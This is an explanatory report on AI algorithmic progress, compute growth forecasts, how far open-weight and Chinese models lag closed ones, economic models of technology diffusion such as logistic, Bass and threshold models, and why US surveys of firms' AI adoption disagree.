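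Gundlach and colleagues' proposed explanation is that some improvements save more compute as models get larger. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced after 2017, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute developers used in 2023, they estimate that the early transformer is 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. Chinchilla scaling, a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, added another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers can reconstruct. A developer working at a very small scale would have gained only about 20-fold in efficiency over the same period, less than it gained from better hardware.

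This is a problem for the accounting, because the formula treats efficiency as independent of compute. Suppose a developer invents nothing and trains the same kind of modern transformer every year, each time with about four times as much compute as the year before. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency, measured against an LSTM, would still grow by 63% a year. Growth accounting would attribute about a quarter of the growth in effective compute to efficiency, although all of it came from compute. Measured against a plain transformer, efficiency would not grow at all. If the developer stopped adding compute, the apparent efficiency gains would stop too.

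The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the 2023 figures come from extrapolating the trend by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. Scale also doesn't easily explain why models kept improving in 2025, when training compute grew little, according to Ho.

Better data is the other main explanation. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) contrasts Llama 2, trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by separately updating the model design, from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the data, from a small 2019 collection of web pages to a much larger and more carefully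 filtered one from 2025. Updating the data made more difference, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Data and scale could both matter, since better data may help large models more than small ones.

### Compute growth and what a slowdown would do

Training compute has grown 4-fold to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. They estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Growth may have been slower in the latest year, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for running AI agents, a measure that also counts memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

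The largest training runs cannot outgrow the stock of chips forever. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the stock grows 3.3-fold, a leading run's share of the stock rises by about a third each year. In 2024, though, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments, so it could still make its final runs larger by doing fewer experiments.

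Money is also a limit. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two more years of 4-fold growth would take its annual spending from about $40 billion to $640 billion.

Whitfill and colleagues forecast how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that efficiency improves through experiments, which themselves require compute. If *A* is efficiency and *E* is experimental compute, then

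d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

where *β* is how quickly new ideas become harder to find and *λ* is how much extra experiments help. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If training compute and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. Halving compute growth, from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, would therefore stretch a seven-month doubling time to 14 months.

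The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. On this path, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Diminishing returns to compute would matter much more, increasing the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. There are some signs of diminishing returns in the Llama and Qwen results.

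The direction of this forecast is more reliable than its dates. Whitfill and colleagues assume that horizons would keep doubling every seven months if compute kept growing at its old pace, but METR's more recent trends are considerably faster. They also assume that progress is limited by compute for experiments rather than by a shortage of researchers, so AI systems doing research could not make up for a slowdown in compute growth. If that assumption is wrong, the delays could be much shorter. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a slowdown would also hold back efficiency in a second way, because developers would no longer reach the sizes at which their methods save the most.

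### Why catching up is faster than leading

Catch-up progress, which lowers the cost of matching an existing model's capability, appears to be much faster than frontier progress, which raises the highest capability of any model.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each level of a general capability index, Scher took the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the decline. His weighted average is a 60-fold fall each year, so the compute needed halves about every two months. The median across levels is only 16-fold, and one level gives an implausible 30,000-fold. Taking other evidence into account, Scher guesses 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

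Results like these depend heavily on which model reached the level first. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on the ECI and used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations in training. Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147 with about 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored 150 with about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. The fall in compute therefore looks far steeper when measured from Grok 4 than from GPT-5. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for both American models speculative.

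A follower can also save compute by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, though that figure excludes the compute used to train the original. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to match a capability without helping anyone exceed it. Developers may also train newer models specifically for the kinds of questions on popular benchmarks. Catch-up progress looks much slower on a plainer test. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

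Prices show the same trend. Gundlach and colleagues find in their other 2025 paper, *The Price of Progress*, that the price of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition. After allowing for both, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the similarity to Ho and colleagues' figure is misleading. The price data measure the cost of running a finished model, whereas Ho and colleagues measured the cost of training one. The paper attributes most of the improvement in running costs to distillation.

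### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Developers of closed models keep the parameters to themselves and sell access. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open models lag behind closed ones, measured as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's score. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, meaning developers cannot see the questions.

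| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, ECI, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, furniture-assembly photos, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
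| Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese and American models, ECI, since 2023 | 7 months on average (4–14) | Epoch AI |

The lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. This suggests that open developers tune their models to the public tests, so the shortest lags in the table probably understate how far behind they are. The figures for Chinese models and open models overlap, since most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

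Open models can lag by four months and still need longer than that to match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that the open model GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, both scored 51, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The gap between open and closed models on the ECI was 8 points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement.

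Unreleased models make the public lag even more misleading. Suppose an open model matches a closed one that came out four months ago, but the closed model's developer had been using it for three months before release. If the open developer released its model immediately, the true lag is seven months. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch AI warns that the real lag may exceed four months for this reason. No public data show how long companies hold models back on average.

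### How followers keep up with less compute

The lags are short given how unequal the companies' resources are. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

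Most of the measured lags are between four and ten months, which fits the higher estimates of catch-up progress better than the standard 3-fold a year. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute, and its compute grows 4-fold a year. If the compute needed to match the leader's current model falls 3-fold a year, the follower will match it in about 11 months. If the requirement falls 10-fold a year, it will take seven and a half months, and at Scher's 20-fold, a little over six. This is only a rough check, because a company with a tenth of the budget may still put more than a tenth as much compute into its best model.

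Followers get the leaders' methods in several ways. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which account for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, were both published. Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which ideas have failed, and this saves the new employer some experiments. A follower can also distil a rival's model by training on its answers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* singles out hiring and distillation, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to the short lags.

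SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the result as a cycle. A leading company moves ahead with an advance such as reasoning models. Its rivals work out what it did, copy it and close the gap, until the next advance reopens it. The lag at any moment therefore depends partly on how recent the last advance was. This fits the finding in *How far behind are open models?* that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its open reasoning model R1, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

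## How do models predict the spread of AI across firms?

Rival developers often match a leading AI model within months, but new technologies have usually taken years to spread across the firms that could use them. Models of diffusion predict the adoption rate, which is the share of firms (or of workers, if weighted by employment) that report using AI. Economists and marketing researchers built most of these models long before AI, to explain the spread of seeds, machines and consumer goods. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds only a limited number of formal models made for AI. Nearly all the models can produce an S-shaped curve, but they differ in why firms don't all adopt at once, and therefore in what would speed up adoption.

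### Contagion models

In a contagion model, firms learn about a technology from others that already use it. Suppose that firms meet at random and that a share *P* of them has adopted. A meeting can spread the technology only if it brings together a user and a non-user, and the chance of that is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). The adoption rate therefore grows according to

d*P*/d*t* = *bP*(1 − *P*)

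where *b* depends on how often firms meet and how readily they copy each other. At 5% adoption there are few users to copy, and at 95% there are few firms left to persuade. The technology spreads about five times as fast at 50% as at either of those points.

The solution to this equation is the logistic curve. If adoption levels off at a ceiling *K*, which may be less than 100%, the curve is

*P* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

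where *t*₀ is the date at which adoption reaches half its ceiling. Climbing from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*b* years, which is nearly nine years if *b* is 0.5 and just over four if *b* is 1.

The economist Zvi Griliches made this curve a standard tool with his work on hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began to plant widely in the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted a separate curve to each state and farming district and summarized each curve by its starting date, speed and ceiling. The curves fitted well in all 132 districts, according to Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, although Griliches set the ceilings by hand.

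Griliches found that profit explained most of the differences between districts in when and how fast hybrid corn spread. He reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that share until after 1948. Southern farmers started later partly because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each area and began where the market was largest. Once farmers could buy the seed, they switched fastest where they had the most to gain. Hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20% nearly everywhere, so land that already yielded well gained more bushels per acre.

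Griliches gave no theoretical reason for using the logistic curve, or for why farmers in the same district didn't all switch at once, as David (2003) points out in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*. Edwin Mansfield supplied the contagion argument a few years later. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied twelve innovations in coal mining, steelmaking, brewing and railroads. By Stokey's account, it took between 0.9 and 15 years for half of the large firms in these industries to adopt an innovation, and 7.8 years on average.

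Mansfield estimated the speed of each innovation as

*b* = *a* + 0.53*π* − 0.27*S*

where *a* is a constant for the industry, *π* is the longest payback period that firms would accept divided by the payback period they actually got, and *S* is the size of the investment relative to a firm's assets. Raising *π* by one adds 0.53 to *b*, which is enough to cut a nine-year climb to about four years. The formula fits almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997, but it uses six estimated numbers to explain only twelve cases. In addition, every innovation in the sample eventually reached all the large firms in its industry, so the results say nothing about technologies that stall partway.

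### The Bass model

In a pure contagion model, a technology with no users never gets any, because there is nobody to copy. In 1969 Frank Bass solved this problem by adding firms or people who adopt without an example, for instance because of advertising. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give his model as

d*F*/d*t* = (1 − *F*)(*p* + *qF*)

where *F* is the share that has adopted, *p* is the strength of independent adoption and *q* is the strength of imitation. Starting from zero, adoption after *t* years is

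*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

and it spreads fastest at *t* = ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*), if *q* is larger than *p*.

For example, if *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, about 3% of firms adopt on their own in the first year. After five years, e^(−0.41 × 5) is 0.129, so *F* is 0.871 divided by 2.63, or 33%. After ten years, *F* is 81%. Adoption is fastest after ln(12.7)/0.41 = 6.2 years, when 46% of firms have adopted and another 11% are adopting each year. The table compares this case with two others.

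| Independent adoption *p* | Imitation *q* | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | Fastest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 33% | 81% | 97% | 6.2 years |
| 0.003 | 0.38 | 4% | 26% | 71% | 12.6 years |
| 0.03 | 0 | 14% | 26% | 36% | At the start |

When firms are less likely to adopt a technology independently, the whole adoption curve is delayed by years, even if imitation is just as strong. Without imitation, adoption doesn't follow an S-curve, because the number of new adopters falls from the start as fewer firms remain. If 26% of firms have adopted a technology after ten years, adoption could therefore be about to take off or already slowing down, depending on whether those firms adopted it independently or by imitating others.

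### Threshold models

In contagion, or epidemic, models, firms adopt a technology late because they haven't yet heard enough about it. In threshold models, a firm adopts only once its own gain exceeds its own cost, so it may know all about the technology and still wait. Geroski (1999), in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, calls threshold models the leading alternative to contagion models. David, who developed threshold models, objects that Griliches and Mansfield neglected fixed costs, which can make a technology unprofitable for small users even if they understand it well.

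Suppose that an AI system costs a firm $20,000 a year to run, whatever the firm's size, and saves it $200 a year per employee. The system then pays for itself only in firms with more than 100 employees. If the cost halves every year, the break-even size falls to 50 employees after one year and 25 after two. Few firms are very large and many are mid-sized, so adoption rises slowly at first and then quickly. It slows again when only the firms with the least to gain remain. Adoption therefore follows an S-curve even if no firm copies another.

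Tractors fit this account well. American farmers could buy them from 1910, but hardly any did before 1920, and the changeover from horses lasted until about 1960. The steepest fall in tractor prices came before 1920 and didn't lead to widespread use. Manuelli and Seshadri, whose 2014 study Stokey summarises, attribute the delay to farm wages, which were flat until the mid-1930s and then rose sharply, making a labour-saving machine worth buying. Their model reproduces the whole transition without assuming that farmers were ignorant or slow.

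The price of AI itself cannot be the main threshold for most firms today. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. If the cost in the example above fell that fast, the minimum size would drop from 100 employees to between 10 and 20 within a year, and small firms would adopt far faster than they have. The costs of preparing data, training staff, redesigning work and checking results fall much more slowly, and they vary with the kind of AI. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Adopts AI?* that firms can use generative AI through cheap public tools, whereas machine learning or computer vision usually requires deliberate investment in data systems and expertise.

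The threshold model and the model in which firms learn from their contacts both produce an S-curve, so the curve can't show which is right. Evidence on which firms adopt first is more useful. Large firms lead, as the threshold model predicts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of American firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. In the Danish surveys that Pulito and colleagues analysed, size and digital infrastructure predicted adoption across several kinds of technology. But large firms also have more contacts to learn from, so this evidence isn't decisive.

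The two mechanisms can also work together. Stokey notes that a technology usually gets better and cheaper to adopt as more firms use it, so each early adopter lowers the threshold for later ones. This looks like imitation in the data, but an information campaign would do little to speed it up, while cutting adoption costs would do more.

### Staged models

Contagion and threshold models usually count a firm as a user or a non-user, but many firms are somewhere in between. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) reviewed 197 articles on AI in the workplace and found that most firms were still piloting AI tools rather than deploying them at scale. Staged models therefore divide adoption into steps and estimate how many firms take each step in a given period.

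*About Beyond the Hype*, from the University of Economics in Bratislava, describes how Hojdik and colleagues applied a Markov model to 816 Slovak firms in 2026. They sorted the firms into non-adopters, planners (firms preparing or piloting AI within a three-year horizon) and adopters. In a Markov model, a firm's chance of moving to another stage depends only on its present stage, not on how long it has been there. Unlike most diffusion models, this one lets adopters give up AI, at a rate of 5% a year. Adoption therefore settles between 72% and 88%, depending on the economic scenario, instead of reaching 100%.

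A simple calculation shows how the stages interact. Suppose that each year 20% of non-adopters start planning, 30% of planners become adopters, and 5% of adopters stop using AI and become non-adopters. In the long run the same number of firms must take each of these steps every year, so the share of adopters is

1 / (1 + 0.05/0.30 + 0.05/0.20) = 71%

Doubling the rate at which non-adopters start planning to use AI raises the long-run adoption level to 77%, and doubling the rate at which planners become adopters raises it to 75%. Halving the rate at which adopters stop raises it to 83%, the same as doubling both of the other rates together. This agrees with the Slovak finding that keeping firms using AI can matter more than getting new ones to start. But the long-run level depends directly on the 5% stopping rate, which comes from European economic data, not from the 816 firms.

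Some evidence suggests that the steps differ. Among the Danish firms, a workforce with more scientific and technical education made a firm more likely to adopt core AI technologies such as machine learning. Once a firm had adopted, education had little to do with how many technologies it used, although size and digital maturity still mattered. A model with a single adoption speed would not separate these effects.

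### How AI differs from earlier technologies

AI keeps improving while it spreads, so the maximum share of firms that adopt it can rise. Griliches saw the same possibility with hybrid corn. Farmers in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota stopped at 30 to 60% hybrid seed because it wasn't profitable on poorer land, and he expected better hybrids to raise that share. He later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with an adoption curve that depended only on time, and had tried an alternative that depended on rising quality and falling prices.

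Researchers model such changes in several ways. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the Bass model in which price changes speed up or slow down adoption, and another in which each product generation attracts new buyers and takes some from the generation before. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) adds together three logistic curves, one each for older machine learning, for generative AI and agents, and for more autonomous systems. Their ceilings are 4, 3.5 and 2.5 points on a ten-point scale of transformation. The author chose these numbers, so the method allows for a rising ceiling but doesn't predict how far it will rise.

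Improvements in AI can speed up adoption or delay it. In a threshold model, a more capable system raises the gain for every firm, so more of them adopt. But a firm that expects a much better product next year also has a reason to wait, particularly if adopting now would mean redesigning its work twice.

Firms can also adopt AI one task at a time, much as Iowa's farmers adopted hybrid corn gradually. Almost none of the farmers planted all their land with hybrid seed the first time they tried it, so the share of farmers using it was well above the share of land planted with it. In the American data, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. If half of all firms used AI, but each for only a tenth of its work, AI would be involved in about 5% of all work (assuming firms of equal size). Forecasts of the adoption rate are therefore a poor guide to how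 much of their work firms use AI for, which may grow later and more slowly.

A firm can stop using AI more easily than it can scrap a steel mill, so modellers subtract a term from the Bass equation for adopters who leave. If 5% of adopters left each year in the earlier example (*p* = 0.03, *q* = 0.38), adoption would level off at 88% instead of 100%. Use can also fall and recover within a single firm. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) follows a document-analysis tool for 18 months among 1,200 workers at one large company. Weekly use dipped, then recovered as the tool changed from a separate chat window into part of the normal workflow and later into an agent. Logistic and Bass curves fitted this path poorly because neither can go down. One unnamed company is weak evidence about firms in general, but the case shows how a temporary fall could mislead a forecaster.

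### The GREDEG forecast

*The Heterogeneous Diffusion of AI* (Wang, Yi and Harting, 2026), a June working paper from the French research group GREDEG, gives the most detailed recent forecast. It extends the Bass model to cover individuals and organisations together, and divides each population into types that adopt at different speeds. Adoption in each population encourages adoption in the other. Barriers to adoption weaken as the process goes on, and productivity gains feed back into the model.

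Wang and colleagues estimated the basic parameters from surveys of individuals and organisations in 45 countries between 2020 and 2025. They then chose values for the extended model's remaining parameters so that it behaves realistically, and simulated ten years. In the benchmark run, 50% of organisations use AI by 2029 and 74% by 2033. The fastest type of firm reaches 50% adoption 5.2 years before the slowest, which accounts for most of the six-year gap in the data between firms of different sizes.

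In the cross-country data, spillover from individuals did the most to speed up adoption by organisations. Wang and colleagues did not detect imitation among organisations, the mechanism at the centre of Mansfield's and Bass's models. Their panel for this test covers only two years, so imitation may exist but be too weak or slow to show up yet. If it is absent, organisational adoption will follow an S-curve only if something else speeds it up, such as growing use by individuals or falling barriers.

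The spillover has a plausible mechanism. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) use a representative survey of nearly 10,000 employees to describe how AI enters workplaces both through employers and through employees who start using it on their own. However, a comparison between countries is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Good internet access, an educated population or a large technology sector would encourage both individuals and firms to adopt AI, so the two adoption rates would rise together even if neither influenced the other.

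Two simpler curves give a rough check of how much the forecast depends on the mechanism. Suppose that 20% of organisations used AI in 2025, the figure for the European Union in Eurostat's survey, and that 50% do by 2029. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is symmetrical and would reach 80% by 2033. If there were no imitation and the chance of adopting were constant, the share of organisations not using AI would fall from 80% to 50% in the first four years and by the same proportion in the next four, so adoption would reach 69%. The GREDEG figure of 74% lies between the two. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from assuming that adoption reaches 50% by 2029 and doesn't meet a ceiling. If both assumptions hold, the choice of mechanism has a fairly small effect on the forecast for 2033.

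Wang and colleagues also simulated policies and found that education and training increased adoption the most per unit of "intervention intensity", while direct subsidies did the most to narrow the gap between large and small firms. The subsidy result makes sense in a threshold model, because a fixed cost is a greater burden for small firms. But a unit of intervention intensity isn't a sum of money, so the comparison doesn't show which policy is better value for money. A higher adoption rate also doesn't guarantee an immediate rise in output. Some firms go through a productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls while they reorganise and rises only later.

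### Why early data settle little

The ceiling is the hardest part of a diffusion curve to estimate early on. Suppose 4% of firms used AI in October 2023 and 20% in July 2026, figures close to the US Census Bureau's survey results. A logistic curve can pass through both points with almost any ceiling above 20%. The table shows the curves for ceilings of 40% and 90%.

| | Ceiling of 40% | Ceiling of 90% |
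|---|---|---|
| Speed *b* | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Adoption in July 2025 | 12% | 12% |
| Adoption in July 2026 | 20% | 20% |
| Adoption in July 2027 | 28% | 32% |
| Adoption in July 2029 | 37% | 61% |
| Date of fastest spread | July 2026 | Mid-2028 |

Between the two known points, the curves differ by less than one percentage point, which is too little for a survey to detect reliably. Three years later they are 24 points apart. With the lower ceiling, the fastest growth is already over, and adoption never reaches the 50% that Wang and colleagues forecast for 2029. With the higher ceiling, it passes 50% during 2028. The curve with the lower ceiling has the higher speed, *b*, so a forecaster who looked only at *b* would wrongly expect more adoption on that curve.

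The real data are harder to forecast from than this example because the two figures come from different survey questions. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives the 2023 figure as 3.7%, which counts firms that used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports 10% just before the change and 19.8% in a later survey. If the new wording would have raised the 2023 figure to about 7%, in proportion to the jump from 10% to 18% around the change, the same method gives 34% and 47% for July 2029. With the 90% ceiling, the wording alone changes the forecast by 14 points.

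Choosing a different measure of adoption changes the estimated speed even more. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits a logistic curve to nine years of McKinsey's company surveys and gets a speed of 0.25 a year. A fit to the share of American job advertisements that mention AI gives 0.13. Adoption would take about 18 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling at the first speed, and about 34 years at the second. The paper uses 0.85 for its own forecast of AI agents, which shortens the climb to about five years. It argues that agents spread faster than AI as a whole, but there is no long data series on agents to confirm this.

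Better statistical methods can only partly improve early forecasts. Bass's original method regresses the number of new adopters in each period on the total so far and the square of that total. Forecasters infer the ceiling from the coefficient on the square, which is hard to estimate until growth has visibly begun to slow. Langrené and colleagues report that the method also tends to underestimate imitation. They cite a study in which a search technique modelled on natural selection did better than several other methods on data from before new adoptions peaked. Bayesian estimation instead starts from the parameters of similar products and adjusts them as data arrive. The early forecast then depends largely on which products the forecaster considers similar. Even among Mansfield's twelve innovations, the time taken to reach half of the firms varied nearly seventeenfold.

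## How widely have firms adopted AI, and why do surveys disagree?

In the US Census Bureau's survey, 25% of American firms had used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026. Surveys of workers and executives give rates from about 40% to almost 80%. Much of the difference comes from whether a survey counts firms or people, and from how much use counts as adoption.

### The Census survey

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, calls the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) the best source for the share of American businesses that have adopted AI. Each year the bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees, leaving out farms, railroads and public administration (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). It divides them into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm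 gets the same questions every 12 weeks. Firms don't have to answer, and the bureau weights the replies to correct for lower response rates in some states, sectors and broad size classes.

The main question is whether the business used AI in any of its functions during the previous two weeks. From November 2025 to February 2026, the bureau also sent a supplement to the whole sample. About 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The adoption rates of 18% by firm and 32% by employment come from this supplement.

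The second figure is higher because large firms use AI more and employ most people. The table shows Allen's size distribution of American firms alongside AI use rates from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), which averaged them over the six surveys up to 4 October 2026. The rate for the smallest class is a simple average of the rates for its four subgroups.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
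|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by the share of firms gives 23%, which matches the bureau's national average for those six surveys. Weighting it by employment gives 34%. The true employment-weighted rate is probably higher, since the largest firms in the top class are likely to use AI more than firms with 250 employees. Firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more (23.3%) than firms with five to nine (21.1%). Allen suggests this may be because young firms, which tend to be small, are active users.

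AI adoption varies as much by sector as by firm size. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption in spring 2026 at 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. In the supplement, rates were 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

### Why other surveys find higher rates

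The Real-Time Population Survey covers workers instead of firms. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use it to track generative AI, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports that 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026. The polling company Gallup found that 52% of American employees used AI at work in May, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026).

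Executives report the highest rates. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in four countries used it. In data from Ramp, a company that handles firms' card payments and bills, AI use reached 40% in early 2025, according to *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, an Economist article reprinted in Mint.

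| Source | Who or what it measures | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms | To 1 November 2026 | 25% |
| BTOS supplement | Firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Ramp | Payments by its customers | Early 2025 | 40% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers (generative AI) | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Gallup | Employees | May 2026 | 52% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms, through executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |
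| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, through executives, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% |

Weighting explains part of the gap between the Census Bureau's BTOS and the Survey of Business Uncertainty. In late 2025, weighting raised the BTOS adoption figure from 18% to 32%, still 46 percentage points below the other survey's.

A comparison with the workers' survey suggests that the Census figure misses some AI use. The share of workers at firms that use AI can't be lower than the share who use it for work themselves, and should be a good deal higher, because one user is enough for the whole firm to count. Yet in late 2025, 32% of workers were at AI-using firms according to the BTOS, while 41% of workers in the other survey said they used generative AI at work. The BTOS leaves out government agencies, but that difference in coverage seems too small to explain why its figure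 is lower.

The most likely explanation is that the people who fill in the Census form ignore minor use. Allen notes that the bureau originally designed its question to capture significant use, and that respondents may still read it that way. A manager may not count an employee asking a chatbot to shorten an email as the business using AI. When the supplement asked directly whether employees used AI for tasks such as writing emails or summarising documents, firms accounting for 41% of employment said yes.

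Some respondents may also not know whether their firm uses AI. In late 2025, about 10 to 11% of firms answered "do not know". Even if all of them used AI, the share of firms using it would have been about 29% instead of 18%, so these answers alone can't explain the executives' figures. Senior leaders may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, and they use it more than their staff do. In a survey by the software firm Dayforce, 87% of executives used AI on the job, compared with 57% of managers and 27% of employees.

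The period a question covers makes a smaller difference. In the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), the main question covers two weeks, while the supplement's questions cover six months. The supplement found that employees used AI in 23% of firms, compared with 18% for the main question, and the longer period may explain some of that difference. The workers' survey of November 2025 found a similar gap, with 40.7% of workers using generative AI at all and 35.2% having used it in the previous week.

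Survey results also depend on who takes part. The BTOS corrects for firm size, sector and state, but that correction won't remove the bias if firms interested in AI are more or less likely to answer than similar firms. With nine in ten firms not responding, this bias could be large, and nobody has measured it. The executive surveys include more large firms, which suits an employment-weighted estimate but not a count of all businesses. Ramp's payment data cover only its own customers and miss free chatbots and AI bundled with other software. Consultancies sometimes select respondents for their involvement with AI. IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026), for example, surveyed more than 1,600 heads of AI, whose employers had by definition already adopted it.

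### What the changes of wording did to the trend

The old BTOS question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so a furniture factory that used AI only to write its advertisements could correctly answer no. The adoption rate on that question rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. The first survey with the broader question, in November 2025, found a rate of 17.3%.

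Real growth can explain very little of that jump, because the old series had risen by 3.9 points in a year, a pace that would have added less than one point in two months. By Allen's figures, the change raised the rate in manufacturing by 159%, from roughly 5% to 12%, but by only 47% in professional services, from roughly 23% to 33%. One would expect this if manufacturers use AI mainly in the office. A government shutdown also stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, so it has no readings from the weeks just before the switch.

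A chart that joins the series from the old and new survey questions shows adoption rising more than fivefold, from 4.6% in early 2024 to 24.6% in October 2026. But adoption grew about 2.2-fold on the old question and 1.4-fold on the new one, or about threefold combined.

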